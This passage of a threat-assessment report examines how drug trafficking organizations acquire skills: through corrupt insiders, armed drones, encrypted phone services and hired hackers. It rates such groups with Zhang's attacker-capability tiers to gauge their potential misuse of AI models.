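Threats can replace the money or accompany it. Rotterdam's port police chief has described criminals who throw cash into an officer's shopping cart and, if he keeps refusing, mention his children's school. In one court case, a tax official gave a trafficking group personal information that it could use to pressure people. Claiming coercion is also a convenient defense. When five men stood trial over drug trafficking at Brussels Airport, one lawyer said his client had refused to help until criminals threatened his family. The court still sentenced each man to four years in prison, The Brussels Times reported in *Five suspects imprisoned for drug trafficking at Brussels Airport*.

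All of these insiders were caught or at least suspected, so the cases can't show how often bribery works or how much the most successful insiders earn. They do show that trafficking groups can recruit people with access in several well-governed countries. In each case, the groups bought a specific act or piece of information, usually one that the insider could supply without learning anything new.

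### Few researchers, and poor conditions for research

The evidence that large crime groups lack researchers is mostly indirect, because their staff lists aren't public. Kassa and Costa describe cocaine networks as having a small core that calls in specialists for particular tasks, such as money laundering. The reporting network OCCRP found in *Inside Job* that traffickers paid one hacker hundreds of thousands of euros for fairly basic work. A client with its own experts would probably have got a better price. The shortage is partly a choice. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime points out that crime as a service lets a criminal entrepreneur skip a long apprenticeship. A group therefore has little reason to train anyone.

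Hiring outside specialists has a drawback when a project requires several years of learning, because a specialist takes most of what he knows with him when he leaves or goes to prison. Groups also may not last long enough to build expertise. UNODC cites evidence from the European Union that groups handling only part of the trafficking process tend to be active for fewer years than those controlling several stages.

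Secrecy probably also makes learning harder. Scientific work relies heavily on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to pass on in writing. Zhang cites research that treats this knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programs. Some of it exists only in communities of people who work together. A criminal researcher can't show a failed result to a colleague at another institution or invite a skeptic into the laboratory. Members who know too much also endanger the group if police arrest them. Kompania Bello required arrested members to stay silent and threatened serious retaliation against anyone who talked.

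But secrecy doesn't stop all teaching. Kompania Bello ran workshops to show couriers how to hide drugs during transport. Concealment is easier to teach than laboratory work because a method that fails eventually leads to a seizure that everyone hears about, whereas novices in a laboratory can easily miss a failure.

A group's violence probably deters scientists who have legal alternatives, especially if they expect quitting to be dangerous. Higher pay might overcome this reluctance, and Kompania Bello's salaries and legal cover look like an attempt to be a good employer. Groups can also threaten people into working. Threats are effective for acts that the group can easily check, such as turning a camera or opening a gate, but much less effective for research, because a boss with no training can't distinguish an honest failure from sabotage.

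Educated people do sometimes work for criminals. Lawyers and financial specialists help launder drug money, synthetic drug producers employ chemists, and Sánchez Gil ran a specialist police division. If a group can place someone in customs training and wait for their career to develop, it could presumably pay for a science degree too. But most of these professionals sold skills they already used in a legal job, and none had to build a research program inside a criminal organization. It seems likely that a rich trafficking organization could hire one or two trained scientists, but much less likely that it could assemble a good team and keep it together.

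### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang chose his six attributes for rating attackers by reviewing work on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, including RAND's, and divided each into tiers.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Runs its own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters a model's weights | Extends what anyone can do with AI |
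| Prior domain knowledge | None | Knows the concepts and can follow protocols | Has some specific expertise and can plan an approach | Works and troubleshoots independently | Has intuitive mastery and innovates |
| Organizational capacity | One to four people who share all tasks | About 4 to 12 people with an informal leader | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 30 to 100 people under central command | 100 or more people, with formal knowledge management |
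| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Purpose-built facilities of its own | Large, sustained facilities | (No fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

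Technical sophistication here means skill with AI models. Knowledge of hacking, chemistry or biology counts as domain knowledge, and an attacker's rating can differ by field. Zhang also separates the infrastructure an attacker already controls from its money, which determines what it could acquire.

Zhang based the financial tiers largely on what terrorists and cybercriminals have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which is only tier 3. At the top, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million making the nerve agent sarin. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because there are so few cases. It is also very broad for crime groups, since one with $11 million to spend gets the same rating as one with $400 million.

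The time tiers have a similar problem. Zhang set them using records of terrorist planning and data on how long hackers go undetected in a network, but these cover different phases of an attack. Anything over six months falls into tier 5, so a group that will wait a year gets the same tier as one that will wait ten.

### A profile of a large trafficking organization

Zhang gives two worked examples. One is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, and pursues a plan for months with very little money. The other is a group of five criminals who have moderate funds, use commercial hacking tools and rented infrastructure, and want a quick payoff.

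He doesn't rate a trafficking organization, so the last column below is a new estimate for one about as structured as Kompania Bello and as rich as Omar G.'s network. It covers only what the organization has before it hires anyone for the project.

| Attribute | Graduate researcher (Zhang) | Criminal group of five (Zhang) | Large trafficking organization (new estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 | 3 | 1 |
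| Prior domain knowledge | 3 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Organizational capacity | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Operational infrastructure | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Financial capacity | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Time horizon | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The organization is tier 1 in technical sophistication because its members can presumably use a chatbot, and its ordinary business doesn't require more skill than that. One of them may well be able to run a model on his own computer, which would raise the rating to tier 2. Domain knowledge in chemistry is tier 2 if the organization makes synthetic drugs, since its chemists can follow protocols, but a network that buys finished cocaine might have no chemists. Domain knowledge in biology and hacking is tier 1.

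Kompania Bello fits tier 4 on organization, since police arrested 84 people in the case and the network had a clear hierarchy. The largest cartels have the headcount for tier 5, but that tier also requires formal knowledge management that doesn't depend on particular people. Some groups may partly meet this requirement, since Taghi's network survived his arrest and Kompania Bello held courier workshops.

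Infrastructure is the hardest entry to rate. Zhang's tier 3 includes established procurement channels, which the organization has, along with vehicles, storage and front companies. But the organization has no biological laboratory or cyber operations center, so its rating should fall to tier 1 for a project that depends on either.

The top rating for money is based on the confiscation in Antwerp and the alleged $14 million payment in Spain. A group with most of its capital tied up in its next shipment might only reach tier 4. Time is rated tier 5 because some groups place people in customs training and wait for their careers to develop. The rating would be lower if leaders lost interest in projects with no early returns.

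Zhang's ratings are not entirely consistent. He writes that the researcher has hardly used AI beyond consumer interfaces, which is his definition of tier 1, but rates the researcher at 2. He describes the criminal group of five as having "intermediate" fluency, his name for tier 2, but rates it at 3. He also puts the group's infrastructure in tier 3, which requires direct control, although the group rents it. If each of these ratings were lowered by one, the group would have a 3 for money and a 2 for everything else.

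The trafficking organization's tiers vary the most of the three. It matches or beats both of Zhang's attackers on organization, infrastructure, money and time, but is behind both in skill with AI. Averaging the tiers would hide this and make the organization look like a somewhat stronger version of the other two, at a little over 3 compared with about 2.2 for the researcher and 2.5 for the group of five. The average also isn't meaningful because the steps are not equal in size. For example, moving from tier 4 to tier 5 in money might take a few successful shipments, while the same move in domain knowledge could take a career.

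If the trafficking organization hired one person with the graduate researcher's training, it would quickly equal or exceed that researcher on all six attributes. But it would depend on that one person, whose work no one else in the organization could check.

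## What does the spread of armed drones show about how crime groups adopt technology?

Drones are probably the best-documented case of crime groups adopting a new technology. The Latin American groups that adopted them had money and patience, but few members with technical training. Even so, they went from flying drugs over a border to bombing soldiers within about a decade.

### From smuggling to bombing

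Mexican cartels began smuggling with modified commercial drones in 2010, according to *Crime by Drone* (Ginn and Goodwin, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. Brazilian gangs were flying contraband into prisons by 2014, and in 2015 a drone carried 13 kilograms of heroin across the US border. Groups later used drones for surveillance as well. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* reports that in 2019 smugglers used a drone to watch US border patrols and pick the best moment to cross. In Colombia the first reports date from 2018, when residents of Tumaco saw armed groups using drones to watch over coca crops, according to the UN Mine Action Service's *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026).

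A traffic stop in Mexico in October 2017 turned up one of the country's first armed drones, a quadcopter carrying a homemade bomb. Colombia's military stopped two drones carrying explosives in Tumaco in 2019. Some of the Colombian groups using drones are guerrillas rather than ordinary criminals, but UNMAS thinks they use them mainly to control corridors for drug trafficking and illegal mining.

The table combines figures from CSIS, UNMAS and The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). ACLED is a nonprofit that monitors armed conflict.

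| Year | Mexico, defense ministry | Colombia, defense ministry | Colombia, ACLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | – | – |
| 2021 | 107 | – | – |
| 2022 | 233 | – | – |
| 2023 | 260 (first half) | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | – | 61 | 38 |
| 2025 | – | 333 | 149 |

Outside monitors find far fewer attacks than governments do. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research center in Nebraska, identified 221 cartel drone attacks from 2020 to 2025, while Mexico's defense ministry had counted 605 by mid-2023. Governments can also have reasons to stress the threat, and Colombia's defense minister gave the figure of 333 while defending an emergency decree in the Senate. But Colombia's defense ministry and ACLED agree that attacks there increased severalfold in a single year. The United Nations' *Attacks with Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS) Carrying Explosive Devices in Colombia* (2026) reported a further increase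 of 146% for January to May 2026, and its figures by area add up to at least 121 attacks.

Casualty figures for drone attacks in Colombia are unreliable. Colombian government assessments cited by War on the Rocks put the toll at more than 225 casualties, including 17 deaths, from over 320 attacks since April 2024. UNMAS reports 938 military casualties in 2025, up from 464 in 2023, and attributes the rise to drones. Those totals can't be counts of drone casualties alone, because the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023. The cause of the deadliest incident is also uncertain. Thirteen police officers died when a helicopter came down during a counter-narcotics operation in August 2025. Ginn and Goodwin list it as a drone attack, but UNMAS leaves open whether the cause was a drone or a minefield at the landing site.

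CSIS notes that guns still kill many more people than drones in both countries. Much of the drones' effect comes from fear. In 2023 about 600 residents reportedly fled the Mexican town of Nuevo Caracol amid constant drone attacks.

Crime groups in Brazil and Ecuador have followed on a smaller scale. Footage of a police raid in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025 showed a bomb falling on the officers. Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* treats the incident as part of the growing criminal use of drones. In Ecuador, most of the available evidence concerns prisons. According to Diálogo Américas' *Low-Cost Drones*, the interior minister said that nearly 600 drones linked to crime groups had tried to reach the El Encuentro prison since construction began in June 2024.

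The newest aircraft are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, often straight into the target. Open-source analysts identified the first cartel case in April 2025, but the drone failed in its mission. *The Future of Criminal Drone Use in Latin America* (Ziemer, 2025) describes a Colombian case that June and another in July, when the National Liberation Army, a guerrilla group, reportedly killed three members of the Colombian forces with a similar drone. Experts told CNN in 2026 that nobody had reported such "kamikaze" drones in criminal hands in the region, but Ziemer's dated cases are more convincing than this general denial.

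### The Jalisco cartel's drone unit

The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has used armed drones against rivals since at least 2020, and has a unit called "Drone Operators" with its own insignia. DroneXL (2026) reports that 42 attacks in NCITE's data are attributed to the cartel and 136 are unattributed. If those figures refer to the same 221 attacks, Jalisco carried out about half of the attacks with a known perpetrator. The true share could be quite different, particularly if the cartel is easier to identify because its members post videos of their drones.

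Its rivals have copied both its weapons and its organization. *Mexican Cartels*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, predicted in March 2026 that specialized drone units would become standard among Mexican groups by the end of the year. The firm had only medium confidence in its analysis, which relied heavily on private contacts. It also cited a Mexican journalist's finding that five armed groups were using handheld jammers, which break the radio link between a drone and its pilot. CSIS describes a member of one Sinaloa faction carrying a jammer that retails for about $100,000, a price that a hobbyist could hardly justify but a cartel can pay to protect a few gunmen.

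Ziemer warns against overrating these groups. He describes their organization and discipline as haphazard and says only a small share of members have the expertise.

### Did cartel members train in Ukraine?

Cartels have adopted techniques that the war in Ukraine made common, but how they learned them is less certain. GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) describes how combat footage and technical advice from the war circulate widely online, so nobody has to visit the front to study them. *Fiber-optic drones and cartel members at the front* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports that authorities in Sinaloa have seized equipment like that used in Ukraine. The seizures are good evidence that the technology has spread, but not that anyone trained in Ukraine.

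The evidence for training is mostly journalism based on unnamed sources. Ziemer cites an *Intelligence Online* report that a joint Ukrainian and Mexican investigation found several people with cartel links who joined Ukraine's International Legion to gain drone experience. In September 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that Mexican groups pay or coerce Latin American veterans of the war to fly drones for them. Its sources were a US official and others with direct knowledge, according to unomásuno's *Cárteles mexicanos entrenan drones con veteranos colombianos de la guerra en Ucrania*.

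In a 25-second video released by Al Jazeera, a fighter who appears to be in Ukraine says that he belongs to the Jalisco cartel and that the person filming was in Los Chapitos, a faction of the Sinaloa Cartel. President Claudia Sheinbaum promised an investigation after questions about whether the video was authentic. Even if the footage is genuine, the cartel connection rests on what the man says about himself.

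Life.ru's *СВР* (2026) reported a much stronger allegation, made by Russia's foreign intelligence service in October 2026, that at least 80 cartel fighters had trained with Ukraine's armed forces. Russia is at war with Ukraine and benefits if the United States and Mexico distrust Kyiv, so this number deserves little weight without independent evidence. Ziemer also mentions an allegation that Russia has trained Colombian armed groups.

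If the *Post* is right, hiring veterans probably matters more than sending members abroad. A veteran arrives already trained, and the cartel doesn't risk losing a member at the front.

### Uncrewed vessels

On July 2, 2025, Colombia's navy seized a semi-submersible designed for remote control through a Starlink satellite terminal. It was the first uncrewed "narco-submarine" the navy had intercepted. Ziemer sees it as a local innovation, which makes sense because traffickers in the region have long used crewed versions. Ginn and Goodwin describe an earlier case in Spain, where a drug network that police dismantled around 2021 was producing uncrewed underwater craft able to carry up to 200 kilograms.

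Removing the crew from a smuggling vessel leaves more room for cargo and nobody on board to arrest. A cocaine exporter could afford the technology, since Ukraine's naval drones cost roughly $220,000 to $300,000 each and Ginn and Goodwin value 500 kilograms of cocaine at about $16.8 million wholesale in Britain. But they put the range of such drones at no more than 1,100 kilometers, which is too short for the Atlantic route. One crewed narco-submarine seized in Colombia could travel 13,000 kilometers with 7.3 tonnes on board. Ginn and Goodwin expect only the most sophisticated groups in lucrative markets to use uncrewed vessels.

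The Colombian vessel still shows that traffickers don't only buy finished products, since somebody did engineering work on it. The vessel served the traffickers' main business, and its builders could test it by putting it in the water.

### The steps of adoption and how long they take

The spread of aerial drones roughly followed six steps.

1. A cheap commercial product appeared. Mexico had about 5% of the global market for legal drones by 2016, according to HCSS's *Looming & Lethal* (2024).
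2. Someone else proved its use in war, first Islamic State in Iraq and Syria and later both armies in Ukraine.
3. Crime groups bought it. Colombian traffickers can order dozens of drones online, while the country's military builds eight of its latest models a month, according to WBHM's *Colombia deploys armed drones in escalating fight against drug gangs*.
4. They found operators. Learning to fly a drone takes a week, compared with one or two years for a conventional aircraft, according to an interviewee in Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'*.
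5. They adapted it. Colombian groups recruited people who had handled explosives in the civil war and hired technicians to modify the aircraft. UNMAS reports that the results are uneven, and that overloaded drones sometimes drop their bombs by accident.
6. Rivals copied both the weapon and the defenses against it.

The order isn't strict. Smugglers were flying drones years before Islamic State used armed ones, so the cartels probably had some pilots before they had bombs for the drones to drop.

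The lag between military and criminal use can be estimated for three techniques.

| Technique | Early use in war | First known criminal case | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping explosives from commercial drones | Islamic State, 2016 | Mexico, October 2017 | 1–2 years |
| First-person-view attack drones | Ukraine, from 2022 | Mexico, April 2025 | Up to 3 years |
| Drones guided by fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't block | Ukraine, from 2024 | Mexico, by October 2025 | 1–2 years |

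These figures are rough, and the true lags may be shorter because a group can use a weapon for months before an outsider records it. Even specialists find it difficult to forecast adoption. In September 2025 Ziemer had seen no fiber-optic drones in Latin America and thought they were unlikely to matter much there, because the region's militaries did little jamming. A month later Ginn and Goodwin reported that Mexican criminals had them. Grey Dynamics' *Colombia Drone Warfare* reports that Colombian guerrillas are also turning to them to get around the army's jamming.

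Routine use took longer. Mexico's ministry first counted more than a hundred attacks in a year in 2021, about five years after Islamic State's first bombs, and Colombia went from its first armed drones in 2019 to dozens of attacks in 2024. Lack of skill probably explains only part of the delay, since a group may have a technology for years before it has much use for it. UNMAS links the Colombian surge to the suspension of a ceasefire in March 2024, which gave armed groups more reason to attack.

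### Government responses

Mexico requires registration of drones above 250 grams and, according to FIU's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Policies and Efforts*, has introduced prison sentences of up to 53 years for criminal drone use. CSIS doubts that such rules will achieve much without progress against organized crime. A cartel member who already risks decades in prison for murder seems unlikely to be deterred by having to register a drone. Mexico has also deployed 165 counter-drone systems along its northern border. The defense secretary says they are getting good results, though he is not a neutral source.

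Colombia is spending much more. Its planned "Anti-Drone Shield" would cost $1.69 billion, and by March 2026 the government had invited 117 companies to bid. The army created a drone battalion of nearly 250 specialists in October 2025. A bill to register users and criminalize armed drones was still before the Senate that month, although ministers had asked for urgent treatment. Jamming only partly solves the problem because it also disrupts civilian communications and doesn't work on fiber-optic drones. Attacks kept rising in early 2026, though most of the shield didn't exist yet and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the new units.

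The clearest success against criminal drone use may be in Brazil, where police have broken up networks that flew goods into prisons by drone. Ginn told CNN that this showed law enforcement could adapt. But prisons are an unusually favorable case because police know where the drones are going.

Haiti's government has also used armed drones. Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations between March 2025 and January 2026, including 17 children and at least 43 adults who were reportedly not members of criminal groups. Ginn and Goodwin recommend against this use of drones.

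CSIS favors targeting the supply chain, because most armed groups can't manufacture drones and depend on commercial ones. Ziemer suggests going after trained pilots, who are harder to replace than the aircraft. He adds that this could increase demand for drones that need no pilot, a technology he considered beyond the capabilities of Latin American groups in 2025.

### What carries over to AI models

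Crime groups can acquire frontier models in much the same way as they acquired drones. Both are commercial products that others paid to develop, and a group can wait for hackers, fraudsters or armies to find out what a model is good for. First use could come sooner than with drones, because software needs no shipping. The drone record also suggests that groups will first apply models to work they already do. Ginn and Goodwin's Ukrainian advisers noted that a hired killer can be cheaper than a drone, which is presumably why cartels still employ so many killers.

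Drones are a weaker guide to AI misuse where results are harder to judge. A drone pilot and his boss can both see on a screen whether a bomb hit, so the boss needs no training to decide whether to buy more drones. A group using an AI model for fraud can likewise see whether victims pay. But in laboratory work, a group without scientists can easily miss a failure.

Even drones are harder to use than they look. They can fly and film with little setup, but the Ukrainian pilots whom Ginn and Goodwin consulted stressed that larger operations need engineers, workshops, parts suppliers and good organization. The crime groups managed this partly because the people they needed had already learned these skills in wars. Colombia had former fighters who knew explosives, and Ukraine is now producing veterans who can fly drones, but there is no comparable supply of virologists looking for work.

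## What do encrypted phones and hired hackers show about buying skill?

Someone can learn to fly a drone in about a week, but learning to run a secure phone network or break into a port's computers takes much longer. Most traffickers haven't tried and pay outsiders instead. Encrypted phone companies sold one product to tens of thousands of criminals, while hackers worked for a few clients at a time. Both are forms of crime as a service, and police and court records give some idea of how well these purchases worked.

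### The encrypted phone business

Oerlemans and Royer (2023), in *The future of data driven investigations in light of the Sky ECC operation*, describe how Sky Global, the criminal phone company behind the Sky ECC service, modified ordinary Nokia, Google, Apple and BlackBerry smartphones. The company disabled the cameras, microphones and GPS, so customers couldn't make normal calls, and installed a private messaging app. Messages traveled over the company's own infrastructure, which used servers in France.

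EncroChat charged about €1,000 for a phone and €1,500 for six months of worldwide service with round-the-clock support, according to *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) by Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together. A phone therefore cost about €4,000 in its first year. Equipping 84 people, the number police arrested in the Kompania Bello case, would have cost about €336,000, a modest sum for a cocaine network. If all of EncroChat's estimated 60,000 users had paid the list price for a full year, subscriptions alone would have brought the company €180 million. The real figure was probably lower, because some users must have joined or left during the year.

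Buyers of the encrypted phones were paying partly for help after an arrest. Entering a special PIN erased everything on the phone, and the reseller or help desk could also erase it remotely.

The resellers were often traffickers themselves. Four distributors of a rival phone, ANOM, admitted selling devices that they knew customers would use to traffic at least 50 kilograms of cocaine, according to *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*, a 2025 release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California. They promoted ANOM as "Built by criminals for criminals", and one told his colleagues about weaknesses in competing phones. According to American University's *Operation Trojan Shield*, former US prosecutor Andrew Young said that companies in this market routinely hack and disrupt one another to discredit the competition.

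This rivalry might have helped customers find the safest phone, but hardly any of them could judge the evidence. A cocaine buyer can test a sample, but a trafficker who sends an encrypted message sees the same screen whether or not the police are reading it. He has to rely on what other criminals tell him.

### EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM

French gendarmes began investigating EncroChat in 2017 because they kept finding its phones during operations against crime groups. They learned that the company ran on servers in France and eventually installed a technical device that let them read users' encrypted messages. The French and Dutch formed a joint team in April 2020. Their access ended on June 13, when EncroChat realized that a public authority had got in and advised its users to throw away their phones immediately (Eurojust, 2020). By early July, the Dutch investigation had led to 60 arrests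 and the dismantling of 19 synthetic drug labs.

Many EncroChat customers moved to Sky ECC. Belgian police were already interested in Sky because they had found it on phones seized from suspects. By mid-February 2021, investigators in Belgium, France and the Netherlands could follow the messages of about 70,000 of its users, according to Eurojust's *New major interventions to block encrypted communications of criminal networks* (2021). They made a large number of arrests on March 9. Four years after Sky closed, Europol, the EU's police agency, was still using the messages to map a cocaine and money-laundering network, and the resulting raids led to ten arrests and the seizure of a tourist hotel, according to TechRadar's *Europol mapped a criminal network by analyzing encrypted comms*.

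ANOM belonged to the FBI from the start. In 2018 the bureau broke up Phantom Secure, a Canadian phone company with about 20,000 users, most of them leaders of transnational crime groups, according to Courthouse News. The FBI persuaded a Phantom Secure employee to become an informant, set up a new company with that person as its front, and manipulated well-known criminals into recommending the phones. ANOM had about 3,000 active users until Sky closed and about 9,000 three months later, according to court documents cited by Corder, Perry and Spagat. The Hacker News (2021) reported that, according to Europol, driving Sky's customers toward a replacement had been a deliberate part of the operation.

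| Network and date of figures | Users | What police read | Official results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat, June 2023 | Over 60,000 (estimate) | Over 115 million conversations | 6,558 arrests; €740 million in cash seized and €154 million in assets frozen; 103.5 tonnes of cocaine seized |
| Sky ECC, March 2021 | About 170,000, of whom police monitored about 70,000 | Hundreds of millions of messages | Information on over 100 planned large-scale crimes; no arrest total in the announcement |
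| ANOM, February 2025 | Over 12,000 devices in 100 countries | Over 27 million messages | About 1,200 arrests; $58 million and over 12 tons of cocaine seized; over 50 drug labs dismantled |

Police could read what hundreds of crime groups were planning by getting into one company's servers, or in ANOM's case by running a company of their own, without breaking into tens of thousands of phones one by one. Defendants in the ANOM case tried to have the evidence thrown out, but a US district court refused.

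Still, most customers seem to have avoided arrest. The police operation against EncroChat led to roughly one arrest for every nine users, and the ANOM operation led to roughly one for every ten devices. Some of those arrested may not have used the phones, so the share of users police caught could be even smaller. This might help explain why customers kept buying from the next company after each collapse.

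Some customers spread the risk. According to an FBI affidavit that Gizmodo quoted, traffickers used different brands for different parts of a deal, such as ANOM for shipping and Sky or Ciphr for hiding the proceeds. This was sensible, but by early 2021 police were reading messages on both ANOM and Sky.

Police also got into several of the smaller services that followed, including Exclu in 2023 and Ghost and Matrix in 2024. All three were much smaller than Sky. It is unclear which service, if any, most groups rely on in 2026.

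Police have taken the same approach to suppliers of criminal software, which are also efficient targets because they have many criminal customers. In June 2026 Europol announced an operation against SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, three services whose customers pay to use malware that someone else maintains, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*. The authorities took hundreds of servers offline and froze €41 million in cryptocurrency, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Opération Endgame*.

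### Hackers at the port of Antwerp

Traffickers have also hired hackers for specific jobs. The best-known early case began around June 2011, when a Dutch-based group was hiding cocaine and heroin among timber and bananas in containers from South America. Prosecutors said the group used hackers in Belgium to get into the networks of at least two companies at the port of Antwerp and find the location and security details of containers (BBC, *Police warning after drug traffickers' cyber-attack*). The group could then send its own drivers to collect the containers before the legitimate owners did.

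The scheme ran for about two years. Workers first became suspicious when whole containers vanished. After the first breach was discovered, the hackers kept the scheme going by breaking into the premises and planting devices on the computers. Police suspect the group of importing 2,200 kilograms of cocaine and 1,100 kilograms of heroin between November 2011 and July 2013, according to VRT NWS's *Brain behind Antwerp cocaine trafficking held in Spain?*.

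The traffickers provided the drugs, the drivers and, apparently, the violence. In January 2013, men with assault rifles shot at a lorry driver who had unknowingly driven off with a container allegedly filled with cocaine. The hackers, whom a senior Belgian police officer called "very high level", provided skill the group lacked. Rob Wainwright, then Europol's director, saw the case as part of a new business model in which crime groups recruit hackers online and order attacks from them.

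A later port hacker, Davy de Valk, needed much less talent. According to OCCRP's profile, he lived on social benefits and claimed to have studied computer science. From Rotterdam he sold a €500,000 package in which he identified companies whose containers customs rarely scanned, then used forged paperwork so that the client's driver could collect the drugs after they arrived. One load he helped arrange held 3.8 tonnes of cocaine, worth close to $130 million at the British wholesale price that Ginn and Goodwin use, so the package would have cost less than half a percent of the load's value.

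That load never left Costa Rica. Police there noticed that the container's weight didn't match its paperwork, a problem de Valk couldn't fix from a computer in Rotterdam. Dutch police found the only other shipment that the court tied to him, more than 200 kilograms of cocaine in a container of wine. Police seldom learn about shipments that get through, so these two failures don't show how often he succeeded. European police believe that criminals have used his kind of fraud, with stolen container codes, to bring at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Rotterdam and Antwerp since 2018.

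In September 2020 de Valk got into an Antwerp terminal's systems with the help of a bribed office clerk. Ken Munro, a British security consultant who reviewed the attack, called it "pretty low skill work" and said it would have set off plenty of alerts in a port that was looking for them. De Valk was reading the user manual for the terminal's container software as he worked out how to use it. Investigators found signs that he still had access seven months later. How much skill a group has to buy depends on how well the target defends itself, and a mediocre hacker was enough for this terminal.

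De Valk and his partners planned the job over Sky ECC and gave the clerk a Sky phone too. When police broke into Sky, the messages became the evidence against De Valk. A Dutch court sentenced him to 10 years in 2022. The seven-year sentence that TechNadu reported is probably the result of an appeal in the same case.

In his defense, de Valk said he had been researching a video game about the drug trade and had sold his clients only bad information. The court found this completely implausible. But if it had been true, his clients would have had trouble finding out before they lost a shipment.

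### The Sinaloa Cartel's hacker in Mexico City

In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case against Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán's cartel, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that it had hired a hacker who offered "a menu of services" for exploiting phones and other devices. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy and identified several of interest, including an FBI assistant legal attaché, an official who works with local police. The hacker then used the attaché's phone number to get call records and location data, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025).

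The FBI said the hacker also used Mexico City's camera system to follow the official and identify people the official met. According to the case agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate, and sometimes kill, potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

If the account is accurate, the cartel bought something close to an intelligence operation against a US agency. But the evidence is thin. It comes from one person with cartel connections and from the FBI, and the public version of the audit doesn't name the hacker or explain how the hacker got the data. The hacker may have broken into the systems, or may have paid employees at a phone company and a camera control room, in which case the cartel had hired a broker of insiders. The cartel had little reason to care which it was, but the difference matters for a threat model because a group that relies on corrupt employees would gain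 less from an AI model that is good at hacking.

The Inspector General warns that commercial technology has made it easier than ever for criminal enterprises to exploit the data people leave behind. Some of this requires almost no skill. In another case in the audit, the head of a crime family who suspected an employee of informing went through the employee's call logs and looked up a number online.

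Commercial spyware, which secretly copies data from an infected phone, would be an obvious purchase for a cartel that wants to find witnesses. The public account of the Mexico City case doesn't mention spyware, so it isn't evidence that the Sinaloa Cartel had any. The best-known vendors say they sell only to governments, so a crime group's easiest route to their products is probably a corrupt official who already has access and will look up a target for money. The group would get the information without owning the tool or knowing how to operate it.

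Criminals have used other government equipment in this way. In Popular Science's *Radio Tecnico* (2014), a former US official said that the Zetas, a Mexican cartel, had infiltrated the Nuevo Laredo police so deeply that they could use the city's emergency call center to run their own information network.

### Who built the Zetas' radio network?

The Zetas began as the armed wing of the Gulf Cartel, which recruited them largely from the Mexican police and military. They had a private radio network and supposedly kidnapped the engineers who built it. An interviewee in Vice's *Los Zetas Drug Cartel Have Their Own Radio Network* claimed that the Zetas abduct engineers, make them work and then dispose of them.

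Kidnapped engineers may have helped maintain or extend the network, but they probably didn't design it. Work on it started around 2004 in the border city of Matamoros, and by 2008 it operated in most Mexican states, according to Popular Science. The man in charge, José Luis del Toro Estrada, ran a small shop selling two-way radios and car alarms in McAllen, Texas. US agents arrested him in September 2008. One of the first known abductions came nine months later, when gunmen took nine technicians of the phone company Nextel from a hotel in Nuevo Laredo.

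Even the link between the kidnappings and the network is an inference. Public Radio Tulsa (2011) reported that at least 13 mobile phone technicians had disappeared in northeastern Mexico over two years and that none had returned alive. Popular Science reported at least 36 missing engineers and specialists from 2009 onward, some of them from the state oil company and IBM. A cartel's need for radio engineers could plausibly explain some of these cases. But the Zetas also kidnapped many people for other reasons, and no survivor has described working on the network.

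It isn't clear how the cartel found del Toro Estrada or whether he had any formal training. According to the Arizona Daily Star, his plea agreement says he employed communications specialists to run the system and research new technology. Vice's interviewee had also predicted that the Zetas would do no research of their own. The plea agreement contradicts this, although the research may have been little more than comparing commercial products.

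All the equipment was legally available. It cost millions of dollars according to the plea agreement, and tens of millions by Popular Science's estimate. The cartel's local bosses paid for their own towers and radios. By December 2011 the Mexican army had seized 167 antennas, 155 repeaters (which boost radio signals) and 1,446 radios. US officials described a single network that stretched from the border to Guatemala. A Mexican military official denied that the armed forces were attacking a single network covering the whole Gulf Coast. Halverson (2016), in *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development*, agrees with the US officials about its extent and says that it stood for six years. Even if it was several regional networks, building it was a substantial engineering project for a group of smugglers and former soldiers.

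Del Toro Estrada began cooperating with US drug agents after his arrest and was free in less than four years. His information probably helped the Mexican military find the towers. But the cartel put up new ones after the soldiers left, so it evidently still had people who knew how to build them. By giving one specialist a staff, the cartel had come closer to having the skill itself instead of hiring it.

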